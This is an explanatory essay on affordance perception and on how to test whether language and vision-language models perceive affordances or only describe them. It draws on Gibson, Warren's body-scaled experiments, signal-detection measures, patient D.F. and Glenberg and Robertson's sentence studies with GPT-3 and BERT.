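# Testing whether language and vision models perceive affordances or only describe them

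## What an affordance is, and what perceiving one would mean

An affordance is an action that the surroundings make possible for a particular agent, given its body and abilities. A ledge 40 centimetres high affords sitting to most adults, since it comes up to about their knees. The same ledge comes up to a toddler's hips and affords climbing. The affordances differ because adults and toddlers differ in action capability, meaning what an agent's body can do, including how far it can reach, how strong it is, how high it can step and how wide it can grip.

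The American psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance" in the 1960s from the verb "to afford". In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book, he defined affordances as what the environment offers an animal, whether good or bad for it. His basic example is the ground, which supports an animal if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough for the animal's size and rigid enough for its weight. A physicist could measure all four properties in standard units, but whether a surface offers support also depends on the animal, since a pond holds up a water bug but not a dog. A surface with these properties at knee height is a seat, whatever its colour and whether it is natural or man-made. Similarly, a person can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one, because its sides are further apart than the hand can span. Experimenters later expressed such comparisons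 as body-scaled ratios, which divide a measure of the surroundings by a measure of the body.

An affordance exists whether or not anyone notices or wants it. Gestalt psychologists had earlier observed that things seem to call for actions, and one of them, Kurt Koffka, held that a postbox has this attraction only for someone with a letter to post. Gibson agreed that the attraction comes and goes, but he distinguished it from the affordance. The postbox still affords mailing letters to people in a community with a postal system, including those with nothing to send. A test is possible only because of this independence. If the ledge affords sitting to a given adult regardless of what anyone thinks, a perceiver's judgement can be scored as right or wrong against that fact.

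### Direct perception and the objection to it

Most of the controversy concerns how animals find out about affordances. On the usual account of vision, an observer first registers shape, size, colour and distance, and then works out from memory what the thing is good for. Gibson held that the observer perceives the use itself. He thought people can pick out the separate qualities when an experimenter asks them to, but ordinarily don't notice them.

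For this to be true, the light that reaches the eye has to contain enough information. Surfaces reflect light in patterns that depend on the room's layout. As the observer moves, the structure of the light changes, but certain relations within it stay constant, which Gibson called "invariants". Someone walking towards a wall sees its texture expand, slowly at first and then very rapidly just before contact. If they walk towards an open doorway, the gap also expands, but it reveals more of what lies beyond. They can use this difference to steer without estimating distance in metres. The observer also sees their own legs and hands, and Gibson concluded that "to perceive the world is to co-perceive oneself". For example, a perceiver needs some information about its knees to see a ledge as knee-high.

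A stone can serve as a missile, a paperweight, a hammer or a piece of a wall. On Gibson's view, a person can see these uses whatever they call the stone, or without naming it at all. He also allowed for learning: a child first perceives what things afford her own legs and hands, and only later what they afford other people. A model that answers questions about a photograph, by contrast, starts with many names for things and always judges what they afford someone else's body.

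Fodor and Pylyshyn (1981) made the best-known objection in *How direct is visual perception?*, where they asked what counts as picking up information. If people can tell by looking that something is a shoe, one can always say that they do it by picking up the property of being a shoe, which all shoes share. The art historian Bernard Berenson could recognise a genuine Leonardo, and one could equally say that he did it by picking up the property of having been painted by Leonardo. Because this kind of explanation is available for every possible feat of perception, it doesn't explain any of them.

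Fodor and Pylyshyn then tried to repair Gibson's idea by limiting pickup to properties that have a lawful connection with light. The slant and texture of surfaces meet this condition. But there is presumably no law about how edible things or writing implements, as classes, structure the light, and being edible and being good to write with are the sort of properties Gibson meant by affordances. So either the observer infers edibility from colour, shape and smell, as in the theory Gibson set out to replace, or the notion of pickup again has no limits.

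Mistakes are also awkward for the theory. Gibson discussed two, both involving glass. In the "visual cliff" experiment of 1960, a sturdy sheet of plate glass extended over a drop, and many crawling infants patted the glass but still would not venture onto it. Adults sometimes walk into closed glass doors. In both cases, he said, the light specified air where there was glass. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that a bird flies into a window that a person avoids, although the light may be the same for both. The obvious explanation is that people know more about windows. That would make perception depend on what the perceiver does with the light as well as on what the light contains.

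Gibson's defenders replied in the same journal that year. They objected that "shoe" names a kind of object, not an affordance, and that their critics took perception to end in a judgement, whereas Gibson took it to end in a suitable adjustment of what the animal is doing. They also sketched the missing laws. The marsh periwinkle, a snail, climbs the nearest plant stem when the tide comes in. Suppose that in its marsh, upright opaque surfaces of a certain size relative to the snail are reliably climbable, and that only those surfaces structure light in a particular way. Then these two regularities let the light specify climbability, and the snail doesn't need to infer anything. Their other example was a limpet that flees or attacks its predators depending on its own size. Above one size it attacks a small predatory snail but still flees a starfish, and above a larger size it attacks both.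 Its response therefore can't be predicted from the predator's species alone. Favela and a co-author have since argued that the problem of illusion disappears if we treat perceiving and acting as a single engagement with affordances.

The reply gives "pickup" some content, because the two regularities can be checked in the marsh, but they hold only there. A post of greased plastic might look like a stem to the snail and be impossible to climb. The snail's success on real stems would not tell us whether it responds to climbability or to the look that normally accompanies it. Fodor and Pylyshyn's procedure for this kind of question is to separate two things that normally go together and see which one the perceiver follows. People see objects in a hologram, which reproduces the light from objects that aren't there, and they see nothing when the lamps are off, even though the objects in the room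 remain. Fodor and Pylyshyn took this to show that vision detects only properties of light and infers the rest. The procedure can be used even if one doubts that conclusion, and it works equally well on snails, people and models.

### Where the affordance is

People who accept the concept still disagree about what sort of thing an affordance is, as the blog post *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* (2026) acknowledges. The psychologist Michael Turvey treated affordances as dispositions of the environment, like the fragility of a window pane, which shows only when something strikes the pane. Each disposition has a partner in the animal. For example, climbing occurs when a climbable stem is paired with a snail that can climb. The philosopher Anthony Chemero instead takes affordances to be relations between animals and features of their surroundings, so neither has the affordance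 alone. Stoffregen, in *Affordances as Properties of the Animal-Environment System* (2003), also rejected the view that affordances are dispositions and attributed them to the animal and environment taken together. He suggested that Turvey's definition may undermine the claim that animals perceive affordances directly.

The choice between these views affects what counts as a test item. If affordances belong to things, it makes sense to start from the ledge, look for the visible features that make it good for sitting, and test whether a model responds to them while the sitter is held constant. If affordances are relations, the item is the pair of ledge and sitter, so changing the sitter creates a new item even when the image stays the same. The two views are closer than they sound, because Turvey's dispositions also need a matching ability in the animal. A dataset that labels every chair "sittable"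 fits neither view, because it leaves out the sitter.

Such a dataset is closer to the word's meaning in design. Donald Norman, who brought the term into that field in 1988, applied it to the actions that a user readily perceives as possible. A strong person could throw an armchair and sit on a softball, and both actions are affordances in Gibson's sense. Norman's sense covers what people would be likely to do, which is sit on the chair and throw the ball. He later regretted the confusion and proposed "signifier" for the cue that shows where to act. The difference between Gibson's and Norman's senses matters for language models because text about chairs and balls mostly describes how people usually use them. A system could learn Norman's affordances thoroughly from text that gives it little information about Gibson's.

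Whether an action is available is a separate question from whether it appears to be. *Technology Affordances*, Gaver's 1991 paper on the design of computer interfaces, separates affordances from the information that reveals them. Gaver wrote that perceptible affordances link perception to action, while hidden and false ones lead to mistakes. Combining the answers to these two questions gives four cases, and the glass examples fall into two of them.

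| | The action appears available | The action does not appear available |
|---|---|---|
| **The action is available** | Perceptible affordance: an open doorway affords walking through | Hidden affordance: strong, clear glass over a drop affords crawling across |
| **The action is not available** | False affordance: a closed glass door looks like a way through | Correct rejection: a brick wall neither offers a way through nor seems to |

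A test limited to open doorways and ordinary chairs covers only the upper left cell, where a model that answered "yes" to everything would get a perfect score. Adding brick walls would expose that model, but not one that judges by appearance, because appearance and fact agree in both cells. They differ only for hidden and false affordances, which are also the cases where a robot can be damaged or a person who relies on a model's advice can be hurt.

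### What the models take in and put out

A vision-language model (VLM) takes in images and text and produces text. One component converts the image into a long series of numbers, and a language model combines these with the words of the question to produce an answer one word or word fragment at a time. Shown a photograph of the ledge and asked whether one could sit on it, a VLM returns a sentence. Because the model has no body of its own, the sitter's body has to come from the wording of the question, a person visible in the photograph, or an unstated assumption that the sitter is an average adult.

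A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs commands that move a robot. Developers usually start with a VLM and train it further on recordings of robots at work, until it can turn a camera image and an instruction such as "put the cup on the ledge" into commands to move the gripper forward two centimetres, rotate the wrist and close the fingers. The robot carries out one command or a short run of them, the camera supplies a new image, and the cycle repeats. The training data do reflect a particular body, because every recorded movement had to be within the reach and strength of the robot that made it. This doesn't establish whether the model can tell what a different robot could do.

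Both kinds of model learn from vast amounts of text that chairs are for sitting and handles are for pulling. This knowledge is often useful, but it doesn't show that a model registers whether a particular person could sit in a particular chair. The chair may be a child's, have a cracked leg, or stand too close to a table for anyone to get into it. In ordinary photographs, the word "chair" and the possibility of sitting nearly always occur together, so we cannot tell from a correct answer which of them the model relied on. Philosophers and AI researchers use the word "grounding" for the link between a model's words and the things and actions they are about. Affordances are a good place to look for grounding because the relevant facts, such as the height of a ledge and the length of a person's leg, are easy to establish independently.

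One position on what separates perceiving an affordance from only describing it is that perception needs a moving body. This position stays closest to Gibson, who held that the information lies in the changes an observer's own movement produces and comes together with information about the observer. A VLM given a single photograph gets no such changes and has no self to perceive alongside the scene, so on this position it can only describe, however well it does so. The first plausible candidate for perceiving affordances is a VLA in control of a robot. The psychologist Arthur Glenberg has defended a related claim about what it takes to understand a sentence. The obvious difficulty is that people sitting still can look at a photograph of a ledge and judge quite well whether they could sit on it. A defender can answer that those people have spent their lives moving about. That seems right,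 but it means past movement can substitute for present movement, and then it is unclear why recordings of other bodies moving, which a VLA learns from, should not count for something as well.

On a more permissive view, a model perceives affordances if its answers and movements match what a given body can do, across many bodies and scenes, including those with false and hidden affordances. This gives experimenters something to test, but rules of thumb can also produce the right behaviour in a wide range of cases. "Adults can sit on chairs" is correct for nearly every chair. A model might also get the ledge right by arithmetic, if the question supplies the height of the ledge and the length of the sitter's lower leg. Gibson would not have called that perceiving. How the model reaches its answer matters even to someone who cares only about behaviour, because a model that depends on figures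 in the question will fail when it has only the image.

The contrast between perceiving and describing could also be a matter of degree. The 1981 exchange gives this some support. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that every theory must allow some properties to be detected without inference, since inferences need premises, and their opponents granted that inference has a place in mental life. They disagreed about where inference begins. On this view, a model might register the height of a seat relative to a sitter but miss the cracked leg, judge correctly for a walking adult but badly for someone in a wheelchair, or answer a question correctly but still send the gripper to the wrong place. This is probably the most useful position for describing actual systems, but it is also the easiest to abuse, because almost any success can be counted as a small degree of perception. Its defenders therefore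 have to say what the degrees measure and which result would count as zero. This is easy for the relation between a body and a scene, where a model scores zero if its answer about the ledge stays the same when the sitter changes from an adult to a toddler.

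## How experiments on people separate perceiving from describing

Most adults can say that stairs are for climbing. In 1984 the American psychologist William Warren published the first experiments on affordances, in which he asked short and tall people a more specific question, whether they themselves could climb steps with risers (vertical faces) of different heights. According to Lobo, Heras-Escribano and Travieso (2018), in *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology*, he took the critical riser to be the height that people judged climbable half the time. It was higher in centimetres for the tall group, but the same for both groups as a proportion of leg length.

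Riser height divided by leg length is a body-scaled ratio. The units cancel, so a single number describes the fit between a step and any climber. The critical ratio is the value at which an action changes from possible to impossible. *On possibilities for action*, a review of the field by Barsingerhorn, Zaal and colleagues (2012), reports that Warren's critical ratio for stairs was 0.88. Someone with 75 cm legs can therefore step up at most 0.88 × 75 = 66 cm, and someone with 95 cm legs can step up at most 83.6 cm. The second person can step onto a ledge 75 cm high (ratio 0.79), but the first cannot (ratio 1.0).

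The figure of 0.88 comes from how a leg folds. A standing person's hip is one leg length, L, above the floor. If the person lifts one thigh until it touches the trunk, the knee rises above the hip by the length of the thigh, T. The lower leg, which is L − T long, hangs down from the knee, so the foot is L + T − (L − T) = 2T above the floor. Warren found that the thigh made up 0.44 of the leg on average, so the highest reachable step is 0.88 L. This gave him a standard that didn't depend on anyone's opinion, and people's judgements agreed with it. People also judged accurately which riser takes the least energy to climb, which was 0.26 of leg length, or about 20 cm and 25 cm for the two people above.

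In 1992 Konczak and colleagues found that leg length, hip flexibility and leg strength together predicted the highest riser people could climb better than leg length alone. Younger and older adults both judged their own maximum well. The older adults were more accurate, possibly because they are less able to stop a fall after a mistake. A judge who multiplied everyone's leg length by 0.88 would do worse than these people did, particularly for a climber with stiff hips.

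Warren and Whang found a similar regularity in 1987 when they had people walk through openings of different widths. Both narrow- and broad-shouldered people turned their shoulders when the opening was less than about 1.3 times their shoulder width, which is 52 cm for 40 cm shoulders and 65 cm for 50 cm shoulders. A 40 cm body would fit through a 42 cm gap if it moved perfectly straight, but walkers sway from side to side, as Franchak and Adolph point out in *Affordances as Probabilistic Functions* (2014). They add that people's judgements match the openings they can actually walk through more closely than they match shoulder width, so people seem to take the sway into account.

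The critical ratio also depends on which action the experimenter means. Franchak and Adolph describe a pregnant woman who turned sideways and squeezed through openings narrower than her torso measured from back to navel, because her body compressed. Whether she can get through has no right answer until the experimenter specifies how she may do it, and even then measurements may not be enough to determine the answer.

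A ratio also leaves out the route. *Reversible Dynamics, Asymmetric Actions* (Shavit, 2026) considers a car that can have 50 cm of clearance once parked in a bay, whichever way it faces. If the driver may switch between forward and reverse only once, backing in can keep at least 44 cm clear all the way, while driving in nose first can keep no more than about 17 cm. The car and the bay are the same size in both cases, so their ratio cannot explain the difference. Similarly, a chair may fit a person but stand too close to a table for them to get into it.

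### Thresholds, slopes and a judge who always says yes

People don't perform an action identically each time, so a critical ratio doesn't mark a sharp line between possible and impossible. In doorways near the limit, the same person sometimes gets through without turning and sometimes doesn't. Franchak and Adolph therefore plot the proportion of successes against the width of the opening, which gives an S-shaped curve. The threshold is the width at which the person succeeds half the time, and the slope shows how quickly the success rate rises as the opening widens.

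For example, a narrow-shouldered woman had a threshold of 46.6 cm and a spread of 0.7 cm, and a broad-shouldered man had a threshold of 55.2 cm and a spread of 1.4 cm. The woman was more consistent, so her curve is steeper. If we read the spreads as standard deviations of a normal curve, she gets through an opening one centimetre above her threshold about 92% of the time, and he gets through an opening one centimetre above his about 76% of the time.

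Researchers have set the critical point at 50%, 67% or 75% success, or at the narrowest opening a person ever managed. The last choice overstates the ability of inconsistent performers, whose best attempt is further from their average. The number and spacing of trials also affect the estimate. Two attempts at one width can only give a success rate of 0, 50 or 100%, and testing openings 5 cm apart can miss a transition that takes place within 2 cm.

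The same method works for judgements, with the proportion of "yes" answers on the vertical axis. If a man's judgements have a threshold of 50 cm but his actual threshold is 55 cm, he is overconfident by 5 cm. A shallow slope means his judgements are inconsistent. In 2008, Ishak, Adolph and Lin measured two such curves for people putting a hand through an opening, one for how often they succeeded and one for how often they chose to try.

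Whether people attempt an action depends on more than what they perceive. Franchak and Adolph report that infants, students and older adults were all more cautious on ledges, where a mistake meant falling, than in doorways, where it meant getting stuck. Someone who refuses a ledge may still see that they would probably manage it.

Signal-detection theory measures how well a judge can tell two kinds of case apart separately from how readily the judge says yes. The hit rate, H, is the proportion of possible actions that the judge calls possible, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the proportion of impossible actions that the judge calls possible. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

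Suppose a test contains 1,000 doorways, 900 wide enough for the walker and 100 too narrow. Three judges might score as follows.

| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes to everything | 100% | 100% | 90% | 0 |
| Discriminates, with no leaning either way | 84% | 16% | 84% | about 2 |
| Discriminates, but is cautious | 50% | 2% | 55% | about 2 |

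The first judge gets the most answers right but cannot tell the doorways apart. (Strictly, z is infinite at 100%, but d′ is zero whenever the two rates are equal. For a judge who says yes to 99% of each kind, d′ is 2.33 − 2.33 = 0.) The other two judges discriminate about equally well but differ in caution. A wheelchair user might reasonably prefer the third judge's advice to the second's, so the threshold is worth reporting alongside d′.

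Easy items also produce a high d′. If a judge's curve has a spread of 2 cm, two doorways 4 cm apart give a d′ of 4/2 = 2, and two doorways 20 cm apart give 10. Scores from different tests are comparable only if the items lie at similar distances from the threshold.

### Changing the body and leaving the room alone

Warren's tall climbers had long known their height and might have reasoned from that knowledge without perceiving the step in relation to themselves. In 1987, Mark put blocks 10 cm high under people's feet, so that they had no such knowledge of their new height. He asked them to judge the highest seat they could sit on and the highest riser they could climb. At first they underestimated the seat height and overestimated the riser height. With some experience of the blocks, their judgements moved towards what they could now do.

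Eye height can explain why the two errors went in opposite directions. Leg length is roughly proportional to eye height, so a person could judge steps and seats as fractions of their own eye height. For example, if someone's eyes are at 160 cm, their highest seat and highest riser might both be 80 cm, or half of eye height. The blocks raise the eyes to 170 cm, so the same fraction now gives 85 cm. That is too low for the seat, because the hips have also risen by 10 cm and the highest seat is now 90 cm. It is too high for the riser, which is still about 80 cm because a block that raises the hip also hangs below the lifted foot.

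Participants consistently overestimated the height of the blocks, even as their judgements of seats and steps improved. If they had been adding the blocks' height to their leg length, this error should have made those judgements inaccurate. This is good evidence that they weren't simply working from a description of their new body. It fits Gibson's idea of direct perception, though it doesn't exclude an unconscious calculation from some other cue.

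The improvement depended on movement. In 1990, Mark and colleagues repeated the seat task while restricting how much people could look around and move. Whether people stood normally or on blocks, leaning or turning the head was enough to improve their estimates, but those under tighter restrictions recalibrated less or not at all. A model that receives one photograph is somewhat like the most restricted participants, so missing information could explain its failure to adjust to a new body.

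Higuchi and colleagues found in 2004 that people new to wheelchairs overestimated their ability to pass through openings, and that eight days of practice reduced the error without removing it. In a study by Stoffregen and colleagues, participants who moved about in a wheelchair for two minutes were better at judging the lowest barrier they could pass under than those who had not practised, even though the practice included no barriers. Barsingerhorn and colleagues describe both studies, along with one by Rochat in which children aged three to five correctly judged that an adult could reach further than they could themselves. So people can make at least some of these judgements about bodies other than their own, which is what a question to a language model usually requires.

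Infants show how closely such learning can be tied to one way of moving. The psychologist Karen Adolph followed babies from their first weeks of crawling until after they began to walk, and tested them repeatedly on slopes. Crawlers got steadily better at telling safe slopes from risky ones, and were nearly perfect in their last week of crawling. When they started to walk, all of them got sharply worse and had to learn about slopes again. When Adolph put new walkers at the top of a steep slope in their old crawling position, about half the time they stood up, walked over the edge and fell into the experimenter's arms.

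If the crawlers had learned as a fact that steep slopes are dangerous, knowing it should still have helped them as walkers. Adolph (2000) proposes that infants learn to keep their balance in a particular posture, and that sitting, crawling and walking each depend on different things for balance. New walkers may instead notice the danger but be determined to walk, so in babies too, willingness to try is not a pure measure of perception. But experienced walkers learned to slide down or avoid steep slopes, and when Adolph and Avolio loaded walking infants with weights, the infants began to treat slopes that were normally safe as risky. Infants adjusted immediately to a change in their bodies when their posture stayed the same, but not when they went from crawling to walking.

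### Doing without reporting, and reporting without doing

In all these studies, people's judgments mostly matched their actions, but in some patients with brain damage the two differ. The best known is D.F., who was 34 when carbon monoxide poisoning damaged her brain in 1988. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014) report in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* that she could still see colours and textures afterwards but could not recognise objects, or even simple geometric figures, by their shape. Doctors call this visual form agnosia.

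*How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* (Milner, 2017) describes the experiment that made the patient D.F. famous. Researchers set a large slot at different angles in an upright disc. D.F.'s reports of the angle had little or no relation to the real one. But she could put a card through the slot from arm's length without difficulty, and video showed her hand turning the right way as soon as it left its starting position. A lack of words can't explain her failure to report the angle, because she also failed when she only had to hold up a card at the matching angle.

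*A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them* (Goodale, Milner and colleagues, 1991) extended this to size and shape. When a healthy person reaches for a block, the gap between finger and thumb is widest about three-quarters of the way there, and it is larger for wider blocks. D.F.'s hand did the same with blocks she couldn't tell apart. But when the researchers asked her to show a block's width with her finger and thumb, without picking it up, her answers were unrelated to the block. In another test, she showed a width of 5 cm with her eyes closed as accurately as anyone else, so she could express a width with her fingers when it didn't have to come from looking.

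People with optic ataxia have the opposite problem. After damage to the parietal lobe, towards the top and back of the brain, they cannot reach accurately for things they say they can see. One such patient, R.V., could easily tell smooth, pebble-like shapes apart. But when she picked them up, she placed her fingers badly and the shapes often slipped from her grasp, whereas D.F. placed her fingers on stable points of shapes she could not tell apart.

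Goodale and Milner explained both conditions with two pathways in the brain. The ventral stream runs from the early visual areas to the lower temporal lobe and produces what we consciously see and recognise. The dorsal stream runs to the back of the parietal lobe and guides movement. On this account, D.F. had lost the ventral stream and kept most of the dorsal one.

One of several objections to the account is that scans also show damage in D.F.'s dorsal stream, and that she misreaches for targets at the edge of her vision. Hesse and Schenk (2013), in *Grasping and Pointing in Visual Periphery*, argued that her deficits are therefore not the reverse of those in optic ataxia. Her misreaching could mean that some movements need the ventral stream, or that she has some optic ataxia herself. Whitwell and colleagues accept the dorsal damage and attribute the misreaching to it.

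Her grasping is also not quite normal when objects are straight ahead of her. Himmelbach and colleagues compared her earlier results with those of 20 new control participants and found that she was slightly worse at posting the card and at choosing where to hold the pebble shapes. But the difference between her actions and her reports was far larger than in any healthy group. Whitwell and colleagues found the same when they combined two decades of block studies.

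The most instructive dispute is over whether touch explains D.F.'s success at grasping. Someone who grasps a block feels it and can correct the next grasp, while someone who only indicates its width gets no such feedback. Schenk used a mirror to make a block appear where there was none. D.F.'s fingers closed on air, and her grip no longer varied with the block's width. He concluded that she had been using touch from earlier trials to make up for poor vision. Whitwell and colleagues reply that people who reach for something they can't touch are only pretending to grasp it, and that pretending relies on the conscious perception D.F. lacks. In support, they note that healthy people in the mirror task open their hands much as they do when showing a width. *A Common Representation of Spatial Features Drives Action and Perception* treats Schenk's point as a serious problem for any experiment that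 compares grasping real objects with reporting their size.

Experiments on healthy people don't settle the matter. In the Roelofs illusion, an off-center frame makes a target seem displaced, and this can affect people's pointing less than their reports of where the target is. *Perception, Action, and Roelofs Effect* attributes the difference to a temporary shift in the direction people take to be straight ahead, which doesn't require separate maps for perceiving and acting. It adds that some researchers failed to reproduce other such results once they included proper controls.

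The pathways also work together more than the simplest version of the theory allows, as Milner emphasises. D.F.'s skill was limited to simple objects that were in front of her at the time. When she had to wait two seconds between seeing a block and reaching for where it had been, her grip no longer reflected its width, whereas healthy people's grip still does after 30 seconds. When asked to post a T-shaped object through a T-shaped hole, she succeeded about half the time and was otherwise wrong by roughly 90 degrees, as if she could use only one line of the T.

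The independence of the two pathways is therefore in doubt, but the difference between D.F.'s reports and her actions is well established. That difference is enough to show that a correct report and a correct movement are separate achievements. A tester can measure both in a model without assuming that it contains anything like the two pathways.

### What to look for in a model

A test can check whether a model names the usual uses of objects, distinguishes suitable instances from unsuitable ones, changes its judgement when the body changes but the scene does not, and acts in line with its judgement.

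Knowledge of usual uses is the easiest of these to acquire from text, but using objects also requires it. *Perceiving affordances and the problem of visually indiscernible kinds* points out that D.F. grasped objects skillfully but did not reliably pick the part that suited the object's use. To drive a nail, for example, a person has to hold the hammer by the handle, although the head is just as graspable.

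To test whether a model recognises steps that are too high or doorways that are too narrow, a tester needs examples on both sides of the critical ratio, including some close to it. The correct answers should come from what people or robots managed to do, since answers based on opinion would only measure whether the model agrees with people. The tester can then plot the model's answers as a curve, compare the curve's threshold with the real one and calculate d′. If the model answers yes every time, the curve is flat and has no threshold.

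If a test has only one walker, a judge can get a good d′ from a fixed rule such as "anything over 50 cm is wide enough". Including both of Franchak and Adolph's walkers would prevent this. At openings of 49, 50, 51 and 52 cm, the woman gets through almost every time and the man almost never. Asking about both people at all four widths gives eight questions, four with the answer yes and four with the answer no. A judge who ignores the walker must give the same answer for both people at each width, so every hit is matched by a false alarm and d′ is exactly zero. The judge's threshold should also shift by 8.6 cm between these two people, which a vague tendency to say no to large men would not produce. Later tests that give models different bodies rely on the same comparison.

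Comparing judgement with action requires the same objects and the same information in both tasks, or Schenk's objection applies. The tester also needs to check that the model can produce the response at all, as when D.F. was asked to show 5 cm with her eyes closed, because a robot that says a cup is within reach and then misses it may have a faulty arm. Agreement between judgement and action isn't enough to show that a robot perceives an affordance, since both can be wrong in the same way. For example, a robot 60 cm wide could judge a 50 cm gap passable and then drive into it.

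## Questions about sentences and pictures

Most tests of models consist of questions, which require no robot or adjustable doorway. The earliest ones used sentences without pictures. For *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, Glenberg and Robertson (2000) wrote 18 short stories in which someone uses an object. In one of them, Mike is out in a freezing wind and can't afford a scarf. Depending on the version, he covers his face with a ski mask (the usual choice), a newspaper (which would work) or a matchbook (which is far too small). Twenty-four students rated how much sense each version made, from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible).

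Glenberg and Robertson compared these ratings with latent semantic analysis (LSA), a method of representing word meanings on a computer. LSA starts from a table of how often each word occurs in each document, with a row for each word and a column for each document. A mathematical procedure condenses each row to 300 or 400 numbers, so that words from similar documents get similar numbers. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their condensed rows, which is 1 if the rows point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. In a test of English as a foreign language, LSA picked out synonyms about as well as non-native speakers did.

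The researchers chose workable and unworkable objects whose links to the purpose were equally weak, as measured by LSA. In Mike's story, the purpose is covering his face. The table shows averages over all 18 stories, with ratings from the students who judged sensibility first.

| Object in the story | Example | LSA link to the purpose | Students' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Ski mask | 0.25 | 6.10 |
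| Unusual but workable | Newspaper | 0.06 | 4.32 |
| Unworkable | Matchbook | 0.06 | 1.31 |

The students rated workable objects three points higher than unworkable ones, but LSA did not distinguish between the two. LSA also failed to predict which stories within each row got the higher ratings. How easily the students could imagine the scene did predict these ratings, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96.

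Glenberg and Robertson's second experiment used each object in both a workable and an unworkable way, so that people could not reject a version just because an object, such as a matchbook, was odd to find in a story. In one story, Kate is cleaning her kitchen after a party. If she reaches up with a broom to get gum off a tile, a ceiling tile makes sense but a floor tile doesn't. If she gets down on her hands and knees to scrape off beer stains, the floor tile makes sense and the ceiling tile doesn't. People again told the versions apart. They could not have done so from the object alone, just as they could not tell which of two people will fit through a doorway without considering the people.

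### The argument that meaning needs affordances

Glenberg and Robertson used these results in a four-premise argument against LSA and a similar system called HAL as theories of meaning.

1. Someone who understands a sentence about an unfamiliar situation can tell whether the people in it could do what it describes.
2. Words are arbitrary symbols, and the relations among such symbols do not determine what any of them is about.
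3. LSA and HAL represent each word only by its relations to other words.
4. People can tell workable uses from unworkable ones even when they have not met either before and the words are equally unrelated.
5. People therefore draw on something besides relations between words, and the best candidate is what the objects afford a body.

The claim about symbols rests on a thought experiment adapted from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. A traveller lands in a foreign country with only a dictionary in the local language. She looks up a word from a sign, then looks up the unknown words in its definition, and never arrives at a meaning. LSA's inventors, Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais, had suggested adding pictures to the table, so that the word "rabbit" would go with pictures of rabbits. Glenberg and Robertson objected that someone would first have to tell the program which pictures contained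 rabbits, which was the link the program was supposed to learn. The objection has less force now, because developers train VLMs on huge numbers of pictures for which people have already supplied that link by writing captions.

The claim that people go beyond what they have met before is harder to establish, because the students may have heard of using newspapers to keep out the cold. Glenberg and Robertson replied that they had tried to invent uses they had rarely or never seen, and that the low LSA values showed the words seldom shared a context. They also considered whether the students had deliberately solved each sentence like a puzzle. This is less likely because people in a further experiment read the sentences about unusual but workable objects as quickly as those about the usual ones.

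To explain how people do it, Glenberg and Robertson proposed the "indexical hypothesis", which has three steps. A reader first connects the words to actual objects or to memories of how such objects look and feel. The reader then works out what those objects afford, and finally combines the affordances, guided by the grammar, into something a body could do. "Jareb stood on the chair to change the light bulb" makes sense if Jareb is a man but not if he is a goldfish. It makes no sense for Erik to dry his feet with his glasses until we learn that he is clowning around in a huge pair carved out of sponge. Unlike Gibson, Glenberg and Robertson did not claim that people necessarily perceive affordances directly.

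The argument has two gaps. First, LSA's failure on stories chosen to defeat it doesn't show that every system trained on words will fail. *Theory and operational definitions in computational memory models* (Burgess, 2000), a reply in the same journal by one of HAL's developers, defended this kind of model. Second, even if understanding requires something besides words, that may not be affordances. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022), a report on a workshop where Glenberg spoke, records the suggestion that knowledge of causes might be more basic. For example, we can work out that the moon would melt if it fell into the sun, though nobody could ever handle either. Glenberg answered that we may reason about such cases by analogy with familiar ones, such as ice in a hot drink.

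### What a model can learn from text

The main defense of word-based systems is that text contains a lot of information about affordances. In *What can language models tell us about human cognition*, Connell and Lynott (2024) point out that people mention beaches and summer together because they go to the beach in summer, and conclude that patterns in language largely reflect the structure of the world. A system could learn from people's descriptions that newspapers are large, light and flexible, and combine these facts to infer that a newspaper could serve as a scarf, without ever reading about one used that way.

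People seldom write down what anyone can see, so text also has systematic omissions. *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances* (Jones, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of pressing the wrinkles out of a skirt with a warm thermos flask. A model's training text probably never describes this, so the model would have to rely on similarities between how people write about warm flasks and how they write about irons.

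Language models find the usual uses of objects easier to predict. Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019), in *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, tested whether language models learn facts such as that people can drive boats. Jones and colleagues cite this work as evidence that BERT, an early neural language model, was competitive with people at predicting what objects are for. To see whether such models could also handle the unusual uses in Glenberg and Robertson's 18 stories, they tested BERT, a similar model called RoBERTa, and GPT-3 on those stories. BERT and RoBERTa have about 340 million parameters each, and GPT-3 has 175 billion.

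These models assign a probability to each word in a text. Surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of this probability, so a word with a probability of 1 in 8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. If a model captures the fact that a matchbook cannot cover a face, "matchbook" should have a higher surprisal than "newspaper". On average across the stories, GPT-3 showed this difference, but BERT and RoBERTa did not. GPT-3 showed no reliable difference between usual objects and unusual ones that would work, so rare word combinations alone probably do not explain its result.

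Jones and colleagues then collected new ratings from 123 students, each of whom saw only one version of each story. GPT-3's surprisal explained 13% of the variation in ratings of workable and unworkable uses, while the object's workability explained 34%. Workability also improved the prediction after the researchers accounted for surprisal, so GPT-3 had picked up part of what people respond to but missed a good deal of it.

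The result doesn't establish that the models fell short because they lack bodies. Jones and colleagues note that the models may also have lacked innate concepts or a capacity for deliberate reasoning, and that larger models might close the gap. They describe an earlier study in which Johns and Jones added people's ratings of objects' perceptual features to a word-based model. The model then ranked usual objects highest, workable ones next and unworkable ones last, as people do. So LSA may have fallen short because it lacked information about how things look and feel, which a model without a body can get from people who have one.

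GPT-3's training data may also have included the test. Glenberg and Robertson had put all their stories on a public web page, and GPT-3 was trained on text collected from the web. Millhouse and colleagues report that when someone raised this at the workshop, Cameron Jones said there was no way to know. He added that models' scores on other tests had dropped when researchers removed the test items from the training data.

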